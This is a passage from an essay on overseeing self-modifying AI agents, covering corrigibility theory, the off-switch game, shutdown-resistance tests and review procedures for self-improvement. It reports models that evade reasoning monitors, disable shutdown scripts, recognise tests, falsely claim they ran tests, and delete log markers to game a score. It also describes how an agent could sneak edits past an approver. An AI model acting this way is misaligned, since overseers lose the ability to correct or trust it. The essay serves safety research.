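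The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor recognised, by agents that made little effort to hide it. A model can also leave its real reasons out of what it writes, and a monitor that reads only the text may then miss the cheating. Developers reported mixed results in 2026. Written reasoning remained readable enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to use it in monitoring, but GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that using AI reliably for oversight remains an unsolved problem. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

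Suspicious reasoning is therefore much better evidence of a problem than innocent-looking reasoning is of safety. Monitors should also check the agent's actions, and a person has to review whatever the monitors flag. Chen and colleagues suggest training agents on tests of how fully their reasoning reveals what they are doing. This could help, but developers would have to show that the agents had become more open and had not just learned to pass the tests.

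## Whether a self-modifying system would accept correction

A monitor that flags a bad plan is useful only if people can then correct the system that made it. People can usually correct today's products, because the developer holds the weights and can stop, retrain or replace the system. This is less certain with the research agent, which edits its successor's training code and could in principle remove whatever makes the successor easy to stop. Whether a capable system would do that depends on its corrigibility, meaning its readiness to accept correction.

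Most of the work on this question is theoretical. It assumes an idealised agent that has a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Saying that such an agent "wants" something means only that it scores that thing higher than the alternatives. Nobody has shown that language models work this way, so the results are best read as warnings about systems that developers might build, deliberately or by accident.

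### Why a goal-directed system would protect its goals

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives the standard argument. An agent that can rewrite its own software has only its present goal by which to judge each possible rewrite. A faster algorithm scores well because it would serve that goal for as long as the agent runs, while a different goal scores badly because the agent would spend that time working for something else. The agent therefore improves its abilities and keeps its goals unchanged.

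The same reasoning applies to shutdown. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess once someone switches it off, so almost anything that keeps it running scores higher than shutdown, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. He also doubts that barriers to self-modification would hold. An agent barred from editing its own code might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer on top of the code and edit that.

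Omohundro allows three exceptions, none of which helps an overseer much. An agent might change a utility function that refers to itself, delete parts of one that takes up too much memory, or start to value revenge to deter an enemy.

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become consistent maximisers because inconsistency wastes resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and never be better off. This is a reason to have consistent preferences, but it doesn't determine what those preferences are about. A consistent agent could in principle value staying open to correction, and later researchers have tried to use this gap in the argument. Omohundro called the tendencies he predicted "drives" because they appear unless designers counteract them, but it is difficult to write down a goal that does so.

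### Three ways of valuing the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and finds that it depends on how the agent values its future. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug in the interface. The bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the top score of 1.

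Suppose, for example, that the agent expects to score an average of 0.5 per move, and each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so continuing to play is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the agent uses the bug, it will have no reason to choose good moves afterwards, and its later moves will earn nothing under the old scoring.

| Agent | How it values the future | Playing on | Using the bug |
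|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| **Ignorant** | By its present utility function, on the assumption that it will keep choosing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| **Realistic** | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change will alter its choices | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. In the worst case, its only goal is then to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to using the bug, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse, because it counts 0.5 for the current move and nothing after that.

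Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it. The 2016 proof is more reassuring because it also covers agents that might choose either of two tied options.

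The proof does not depend on whether the original utility function was the right one, so the agent would protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the designers realise they wanted a patient chess teacher, and that a corrected agent would average only 0.2 per move by the old scoring. Correction would then lower the value of the future from 5 to 2, and the realistic agent would give up anything worth less than 3 to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that an agent meant to learn its goal over time might rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

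The formal result assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification would do, and it covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent would resist its designers' changes, which is an inference from the scores. A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports false wins, because that changes what the agent observes without changing its utility function.

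### Requiring a proof before each change

One way to make self-modification safer is to demand a proof that each change is worthwhile. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a design that does this, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. As a later overview, *2006* (2007), sets it out, the machine's original software contains axioms, formal statements that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and its utility function. The machine then works as follows:

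1. A proof searcher goes systematically through pairs, each made up of a candidate proof and a program.
2. It stops when it finds a valid proof that running the paired program would increase expected utility.
3. The machine runs that program, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. This prevents the machine from taking a small gain that would rule out a larger one later. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal for that reason.

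The guarantee depends on the axioms, and if they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can make a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* adds that if the machine can't find a provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. This applies only to benefits that follow from the axioms. An engineer can try a change, measure the result and keep it without any proof, and working systems that rewrite their own code do much the same.

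A Gödel machine would also accept correction no more readily than Everitt's realistic agent. It can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one. If the designers made a mistake in that function, the machine would first have to prove that fixing the mistake is useful according to the mistaken function.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

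An agent that builds a more capable successor can't check each of the successor's future decisions in advance, because it would have to be equally capable to predict them. It needs general grounds for trusting the successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself. Agents that rely on proof face a surprising difficulty in doing so.

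Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To trust its successor in general, the agent must prove that any action the axioms prove safe is in fact safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system of this kind can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. If the agent could prove such a statement for every action, it could also prove that unsafe actions are safe, and its proofs would be worthless.

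*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which presents work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, calls this the Löbian obstacle. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own, but that successor can only approve an even weaker one, and after enough generations little reasoning power is left.

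The obstacle may matter less for systems that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that it doesn't apply to such agents, though he didn't show that they would preserve their properties. The paper sketches the first basic results of that kind, for agents that maximise expected utility. Language models don't require a proof before they act, so they won't get stuck because of Löb's theorem. But they could still trust a successor they shouldn't, and a successor that keeps its predecessor's properties will also keep the bad ones.

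### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes cite another mathematical result, Rice's theorem, as proof that nobody can ever verify an advanced AI system. The theorem, which builds on Alan Turing's work on whether programs halt, shows that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as never deleting the backups. If a perfect checker for that property existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the backups if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe", so either answer would be wrong.

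Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and engineers routinely produce them, especially for programs they have written with proof in mind. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A laboratory could therefore require a proof with every change the research agent makes to its successor's training code and reject any change that comes without one, although this would reject some good changes.

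The theorem also concerns programs with no limit on memory or running time. A model that produces a single output does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a long enough search could settle whether any input of a given length leads to a given output. For a large model, the search would take impossibly long. No one has defined "accepts correction" precisely enough to search for it, either. These seem to me the real obstacles to verification, and unlike undecidability, they could be reduced by better methods.

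### Corrigibility as a design goal

Since a goal-directed agent tends to protect whatever goal it has, the designer would like to give it one that leaves room for correction from the start. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether this is possible. A corrigible agent in their sense does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
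- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to deceive its programmers or block its off switch. They think adding penalties for these behaviors is the wrong kind of fix, because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers and would search for ways to do it that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

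"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. One utility function scores its normal work and another rewards shutting down. The problem is how to combine the two functions.

Suppose that continuing to work is worth 100 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 50 on average. If disabling it subtracts 1, doing so is worth 99, so the agent disables it. Raising the reward for shutdown to 150 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 125, but getting the programmers to press it is worth 149, if that also subtracts 1. An agent that can't press the button itself might do something harmful to alarm them into pressing it.

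A reward of exactly 100 removes both motives. This is utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which begins with an AI watched by someone whose finger is on a detonator. Fixing the reward at 100 isn't enough, however, because the agent's prospects change. If continuing comes to be worth 200, the agent has a motive to resist again. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the compensation for each action the agent might take:

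compensation = expected value of normal work if nobody presses the button − expected value of the shutdown score if somebody does.

With this rule, the agent has no incentive to change the chance that someone presses the button, and it shuts down when they press it. But it also has no incentive to keep the button working.

### Why indifference fails for successors

Suppose the agent is about to write a successor. Building in a working off switch takes time and effort worth 1 point. To discourage the agent from leaving it out, the programmers set a shutdown score of −1,000 for a successor that keeps running after someone presses the button.

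| | Successor with an off switch | Successor without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Value if nobody presses the button** | 99 | 100 |
| **Shutdown score if somebody does** | 0 | −1,000 |
| **Compensation** | +99 | +1,100 |
| **Value after compensation** | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the switch out and saves 1. The penalty has no effect, because the compensation grows to cancel it. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how severe the penalty. The same applies whenever the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code, which makes the failure especially serious for the research agent.

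Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, so the agent takes bad gambles. The version in the table has a related fault. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of normal work, given no press, would be 10. Because the compensation for a press matches that value, the agent expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. In a more serious setting, an agent without access to its own button could commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would shut it down.

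Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about what might have happened could fix the coin problem. They are less hopeful about successors. If an agent must act exactly as if it had no button until someone presses it, it can't also put effort into maintaining the button. And if it must preserve shutdown no matter what, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still stop. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists among the aims of this research an agent that preserves the switch when it modifies itself and has no wish to press it or prevent others from pressing it.

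"Shutdown" is hard to define once an agent has begun to act in the world. Soares and colleagues ask what a system should do if someone presses the shutdown button while it is running heavy machinery on a building site. Stopping at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down first could keep parts of the agent running for days.

Until somebody has a better design, it makes sense for people to keep the successor's shutdown switch working themselves, rather than rely on the research agent to do it. The laboratory can control the successor's computing power and credentials through a system that neither the research agent nor the successor can change, and test the switch before each new version starts. This doesn't make the agent corrigible, but it makes human oversight less dependent on the agent's willingness to accept correction.

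### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility rather than a fixed goal of its own. The robot is unsure what that utility is and treats the person's decisions as evidence about it. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

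Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which it is and the robot doesn't. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4,

and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The off switch is useful to the robot because the person will press it only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

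Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

That is more than 4 as long as *e* is below 1/3. A robot that expects the person to be wrong more often than that will bypass them, and will do so in order to serve them better. In general, if the action does harm *h* with probability *p* and otherwise brings benefit *b*, and is worth taking on average, the robot should wait only if

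*e* < *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

| Chance of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| **0.05** | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| **0.01** | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

The better informed a system is, the more reliable its overseer must be for it to accept oversight. A more capable system will often be better informed, but its work will also be harder for people to judge, so its overseer is likely to make more errors while the system tolerates fewer. A robot that is completely certain will defer only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The example is persuasive, but an overconfident system could apply the same reasoning to a competent adult.

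The kind of mistakes a person makes matters as well as how often they make them. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code users reject about 3% of individual requests. With the payoffs in the first row, waiting for a person who stopped 13.6% of bad actions and 3% of good ones would be worth about 4.3, slightly more than acting at once. The robot would have no reason to bypass this person even though 86% of the harmful actions would go ahead, so a system's willingness to accept oversight doesn't show that the oversight works.

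Designers can't solve the problem simply by making the robot more doubtful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did the most good when its uncertainty was accurate. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

The model also leaves out other sources of information about what people want. If the robot has such sources, it may do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. A general agent that can read its users' messages and search the web would have many of them.

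Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the person communicate preferences imperfectly and at a cost. It confirms that uncertainty about the person's utility is necessary for the system to leave its off-switch alone, but the table shows that it isn't sufficient.

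### When the system is uncertain about the wrong things

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises what I think is the most damaging objection to this approach. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. The robot defers because it believes the person's decision is evidence about value. If the programmers made a mistake in modeling how the person's decisions relate to value, the robot can lose its reason to defer.

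Suppose the robot's model omits the −20 outcome. The robot is then certain that the action is worth +10. Waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), which is less than 10 if there is any chance that the person will err. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that they are making a mistake. The omission that makes correction necessary therefore also removes the robot's incentive to accept it.

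Soares and colleagues had described a similar case, in which a system aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist being switched off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain about the facts and not about its goal, which was defined wrongly. Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module, which people have verified, is correct. Such a module is much easier to check than a complete model of human values.

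*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the idea to repeated decisions, in which an AI chooses each time between acting alone and asking. The AI's incentive to ask comes from learned rewards instead of uncertainty about what the person values. This is closer to how developers train agents today, but it depends on the rewards being right. If they are wrong in a situation that training didn't cover, the agent may stop asking there.

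### Other proposals and evidence from current models

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would make shutdown conditional on useful work. A system that became able to escape its limits would use that ability to switch itself off, which would warn people that it had become dangerous. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent might do harm in order to get shut down. This is an obvious objection to the proposal, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can overcome it. I find the proposal more convincing as a source of warning than as a way to get long-term work from a system, since the system would always gain from a shortcut to being shut down.

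The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times, while still preferring better results to worse ones for any given shutdown time. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between stopping today and stopping tomorrow will choose tomorrow if that option is made slightly better. An agent that lacks a preference won't be swayed by the slight improvement, much as a person torn between two careers isn't usually swayed by a slightly higher salary in one of them. It therefore has no reason to use resources to delay or hasten shutdown.

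Omohundro expects agents to fix anything in themselves that others could exploit, so such gaps in an agent's preferences might not survive self-modification. An agent that won't spend resources to delay its own shutdown also seems unlikely to spend them on keeping a successor's off switch working, so people would probably still have to maintain it. The first experiments on Thornley's idea used small simulated grid worlds, which are far simpler than a research agent's work.

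Tests on language models have had mixed results. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Some models disabled the script in a fraction of runs, including some where they had been explicitly told to allow the shutdown, while others nearly always complied. The rates varied widely with the wording of the instructions. A model might disable the script because it was trained to finish its tasks or because it protects its goals. The variation fits the first explanation at least as well as the second, and this kind of test can't easily tell them apart, but the overseer loses the off switch in both cases.

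Compliance in such tests is also weaker evidence now that models such as GPT-6.2 Astra show signs of recognising when they are being tested. A model that recognises a shutdown test may behave differently when a real shutdown would interrupt its work.

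## Reviewing the changes a system makes to itself

If people can't rely on a system to accept correction later, they have to check the changes it makes to itself before those changes take effect. Today's systems modify themselves mostly by editing the text and code around a model, and less often by retraining its weights. How much a reviewer can see depends on which of these the system changes.

### What a system can change

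The table runs from the easiest changes to inspect to the hardest, with examples from the coding agent.

| What changes | Example | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | The agent adds "prefer quick fixes" to the text it reads at the start of every session | The exact words, next to the previous version |
| **Memory** | It saves a note that a slow test is safe to skip | The note, but not how strongly it will affect later decisions |
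| **Tools and skills** | It saves a script for restarting a server | The script, but not every situation in which the agent will run it |
| **Surrounding code** | It rewrites the program that decides what the model sees and when to try again | The code, whose effects depend on how the model responds |
| **Weights** | It trains on records of its own work | A huge set of numbers, which reviewers can judge only by testing the model |

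Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes a similar set of layers: original training, later training that shapes the model's conduct, self-description, memory, and changes to the weights during use. Tools and surrounding code have no layer of their own, which is a real gap, because the best-known self-improving systems work mainly by editing their code. Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each layer is to govern:

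load = rate of change × effect on later behaviour × (1 − reversibility) / observability.

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and a small constant keeps the denominator above zero. In Tallam's illustration, self-description changes most often but scores only 0.02, while memory scores 0.61 and weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so the ranking is only as reliable as those guesses. Still, the example is a sensible warning against spending most of the review time on whatever changes most often.

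Changes that are easy to see can still be powerful. Code is much easier to read than weights, but a system that can edit the code around its model may be able to call a different model, which would replace its weights entirely.

### Why undoing a change may not undo its effects

Suppose the coding agent adds "prefer quick fixes" to its instructions, works that way for a month, and saves notes about the shortcuts that succeeded. The programmer then deletes the new line. The instructions are the same as before, but the agent still reads a month of notes favouring shortcuts. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem.

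In a small experiment, Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini either careful instructions that called for admitting uncertainty or decisive ones that discouraged caveats. The model accumulated memories under the decisive instructions and then got the careful ones back. A second model rated how decisive its answers were on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The average rating was 2.0 under the careful instructions without memories, 7.0 under the decisive instructions with memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the careful instructions. The share of the shift that survived was

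(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Five tasks and one model family are thin evidence, and the ratings came from a model made by the same company. A follow-up pilot used ten tasks, models from two companies, and a numerical measure of how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original. By that measure, about 80% of the shift remained. But the memories in the pilot were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, and Tallam acknowledges that any change to what a model reads might move its answers this much. A version with the old instructions and an empty memory would have helped separate the two explanations, but the pilot didn't include one.

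The changes in these experiments were all reversible. The weights never changed, so clearing both the memory and the instructions would have given the model exactly what it read at the start. A rollback should therefore restore every layer together. This is harder if someone has trained a model on the notes, because its old weights must then be restored too. Restoring the system also can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

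### How self-improving systems work

A Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a working system that replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent and repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code.
3. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system scores it.
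4. If the copy still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive lets the system return to an older version when a promising line of changes stalls. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model never changed, and the gains came from improvements such as better editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best.

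Some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run, so the researchers tried using the same loop to remove this fault. Their scoring program relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote into its log. One agent gamed the scoring by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone, and got a perfect score without fixing the fault.

In the original system, a fixed step written by people turned past results into instructions on what each agent should improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. Its coding gains were similar to the original's, from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot set. It also improved at predicting which papers a conference would accept, from 0% to 71% on papers it hadn't seen.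 The 0% is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required form.

To test whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues took some that had practised on paper review and robotics and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds, the transferred hyperagents raised the score from 0 to 0.63, while the original version made almost no progress. Transferring only the part that proposes changes worked about as well (0.62), so most of the benefit came from that part. This is good evidence that a system can improve its own method of improvement, but not that the process speeds up. When hyperagents with and without this head start went on modifying themselves for 200 rounds, they reached 0.64 and 0.61 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

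Some hyperagents built themselves a performance tracker and a memory. In one saved note, an agent recorded that its latest change had made it accept 94% of papers and had cut its accuracy from 61% to 52%, and it planned a correction. Notes like this help a reviewer follow what happened. They also show a system studying its own scores, which it would need to do to game them.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a system that changes a model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes study notes, and a training program updates the weights on those notes. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model learns to write more useful ones. Accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as the model absorbed more passages, it got worse at questions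 about earlier ones.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves algorithms. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each result, and the best programs become examples for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore made a small improvement to the training of the models it runs on.

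| System | What it changed | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | Its tools and surrounding code | The model's weights, the tasks, the scoring, the choice of parents, and the step that suggested improvements |
| **Hyperagents** | Its tools, memory and code, including the part that proposes changes | The model's weights, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
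| **SEAL** | The model's weights | The passages, the questions, the scoring and the training method |
| **AlphaEvolve** | Algorithms that people gave it to improve | Gemini's weights, the scoring, and the decision to put a result to use |

People controlled the scoring in all four. Zhang and colleagues write that fixed selection and evaluation make their experiments safer and more stable, but they consider letting the system edit both a promising next step, and they have already tried this with selection in preliminary runs. People have most reason to keep control of evaluation, because a system that could edit its own evaluation could raise its score without getting any better.

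### Safety can fall while performance rises

Those scores all measured how well the system did its task, so they wouldn't show a loss of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked for one. In its most striking result, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it accumulated memories of its past work, and 54.4% afterward. The share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or tried to make it less safe. The study also describes a customer-service agent that learned from its ratings to offer refunds nobody had asked for.

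The decline probably occurred because the memories were mostly of completed tasks, so the agent learned to complete tasks. Reminding the agent that its memories were only for reference reversed some of the decline. The figures come from one agent, tested on one set of requests before and after it accumulated memories, so they don't show whether the decline would continue, level off or affect a different model as badly. Still, they are enough to show that an agent with memory needs more than a single safety test at launch.

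*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how one lapse can become lasting, using an imagined case of two coding agents that both find a way round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for finishing the task, and uses it again. If a developer later trains a model on the second agent's work, the model may learn the shortcut, and deleting the saved skill would then no longer remove it.

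Reading the training data may not reveal such a problem. Gong and colleagues cite research on "subliminal learning", in which one model passed a trait to another through data that didn't visibly express it. They also caution against overstating the evidence. For example, studies of models that hide their behaviour during training don't by themselves show drift over repeated updates. If several successors share a fault, they may have inherited it or acquired it separately from the same environment, and only a record of what each version came from can settle which.

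### The review procedure

For the research agent, a reasonable review has five steps.

1. **Limit what may change.** The laboratory lists the files the agent may edit and blocks the rest. The agent might adjust the mix of training data but have no write access to the safety tests, the logs or its own permissions. The deleted markers show why logs belong on the blocked list. Tallam recommends treating permission to act and permission to change oneself as separate decisions, which makes sense, since an agent can need one without the other.

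2. **Test the change in isolation.** Zhang and colleagues ran their agents' code in containers with a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computing power. The laboratory also has to test the isolation itself, since OpenAI's failed before the Hugging Face break-in.

3. **Run safety tests that the agent has never seen.** Hiding the tests prevents the agent from fitting its changes to them, provided it doesn't get back the kind of detailed scores that Anthropic's automated researchers used to work out correct labels. As with updates to a medical device, the laboratory should compare each version with the first approved one as well as with the last.

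4. **Have an outside party commit the change.** Gong and colleagues separate proposing a change, selecting it and committing it, meaning the moment it takes effect. The research agent can propose changes and help to select them. Only a person, or a separate program that people control, should hold the credentials to commit one.

5. **Keep a way back.** The laboratory saves instructions, memory, tools, code and weights together, records which version each successor came from, and practises restoring them.

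The last step has to include the archive. Hyperagents chooses parents using a weight that rises with a version's score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. A version that matches the average score of the top three and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.1 (0.5 divided by one plus the number of offspring). A version that scores 10 percentage points lower but has no offspring gets about 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to be the next parent. A harmful edit can therefore remain in a mediocre version and spread when that version is later chosen as a parent. Removing the edit requires deleting that version and checking all its descendants.

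Nobody will run all five steps each time the coding agent saves a note. Tallam suggests matching the pace of review to the deepest layer that is changing, so an agent that only writes notes needs its notes reviewed about as often as it writes them, which is still a lot of reading. A less demanding rule would let the agent use a new note for the rest of the session but not carry it into the next until a reviewer or an automatic check has cleared it. Gong and colleagues describe a similar design, MemTX, which separates writing a memory from relying on it and records where each memory came from.

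Some systems leave no time to review a change before it takes effect. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task. A reviewer would have to stop the work to approve each new tool before the agent uses it, so safety depends on limiting and isolating the agent. The reviewer can still decide afterwards which tools the agent may keep.

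### Keeping the approver out of the system's reach

An approval rule gives little protection if the system can edit it. Suppose the research agent's code includes a check that rejects any successor with a low safety score. An edit that loosens the check has to pass it only once, and after that, successors that would have failed the original check can pass.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) offer a mathematical version of this argument in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They model a program that holds a complete description of itself. At each step, it simulates itself for a limited time, evaluates the result and writes its successor. Their main theorem is that any such program can become any other program in a finite number of steps. They conclude that no safety rule inside the program is secure, because some series of steps could rewrite the rule or the code that enforces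 it. Only a boundary that the program can't write to can guarantee the rule.

The proof does not fully support the theorem. The paper defines a program as taking each step using the evaluation and modification rules stored inside it, but the proof replaces those rules with an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through every possible text in order. A program whose stored rule is to copy itself unchanged also fits the definition, and it will never become anything else. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that a stricter evaluator limits the path a system actually takes, but maintain that every program stays reachable in principle. They have shown that a suitable series of edits exists, but not how likely a real system is to make them.

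Making a rule part of a system's program doesn't protect the rule from being edited. If a laboratory keeps the rule outside the program, it has to trust only the boundary between the two, instead of trusting every future version of the system to leave the rule alone.

The paper also illustrates a risk of judging edits one at a time. Its proof uses three edits to show how a program could replace its own core and keep working throughout. The first stores the new core as unused text. The second changes a pointer so the program starts from the new core, and the third overwrites the old core, which is no longer used. A reviewer might reasonably approve the first as harmless and the third as tidying up. Only the second looks important, and it may be a single line. Reviewers should therefore compare the current version with the last fully reviewed one, as well as checking the latest edit.

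Zhang, Yuan and Zhang overstate their case when they call human and institutional oversight the only outside boundary available at present. Their own result also allows the boundary to be hardware or a separate computer. A disk that the agent can't write to would meet the condition, though people still have to decide what goes on it.

Keeping the approver outside the agent's official permissions isn't enough either, because an agent may gain access it wasn't given, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised the internal service. The laboratory has to consider what access the agent could gain, and keep the approver's code and credentials on machines that the agent's network can't reach. The agent can also influence an approver it can't edit, because it writes the material the approver reads. A misleading summary may persuade a person, and text hidden in the code may redirect an AI reviewer.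 The approver should therefore run its own tests rather than rely on the agent's account of the results.

### How small error rates add up

Even a well-protected approver makes mistakes, and a system that modifies itself often gives it many chances to make them. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes 1% of harmful edits. Out of 1,000 harmful edits, it will let through 10 on average. The chance that at least one gets through is

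1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰,

or more than 99.99%. To keep that chance below 5%, the test's error rate *a* has to satisfy

1 − (1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰⁰ < 0.05,

which gives an error rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The 1,000 counts harmful edits only. If one proposal in 100 is harmful, a laboratory that reviews 1,000 proposals will face about 10 harmful ones, and the 1% test has a 10% chance of missing at least one.

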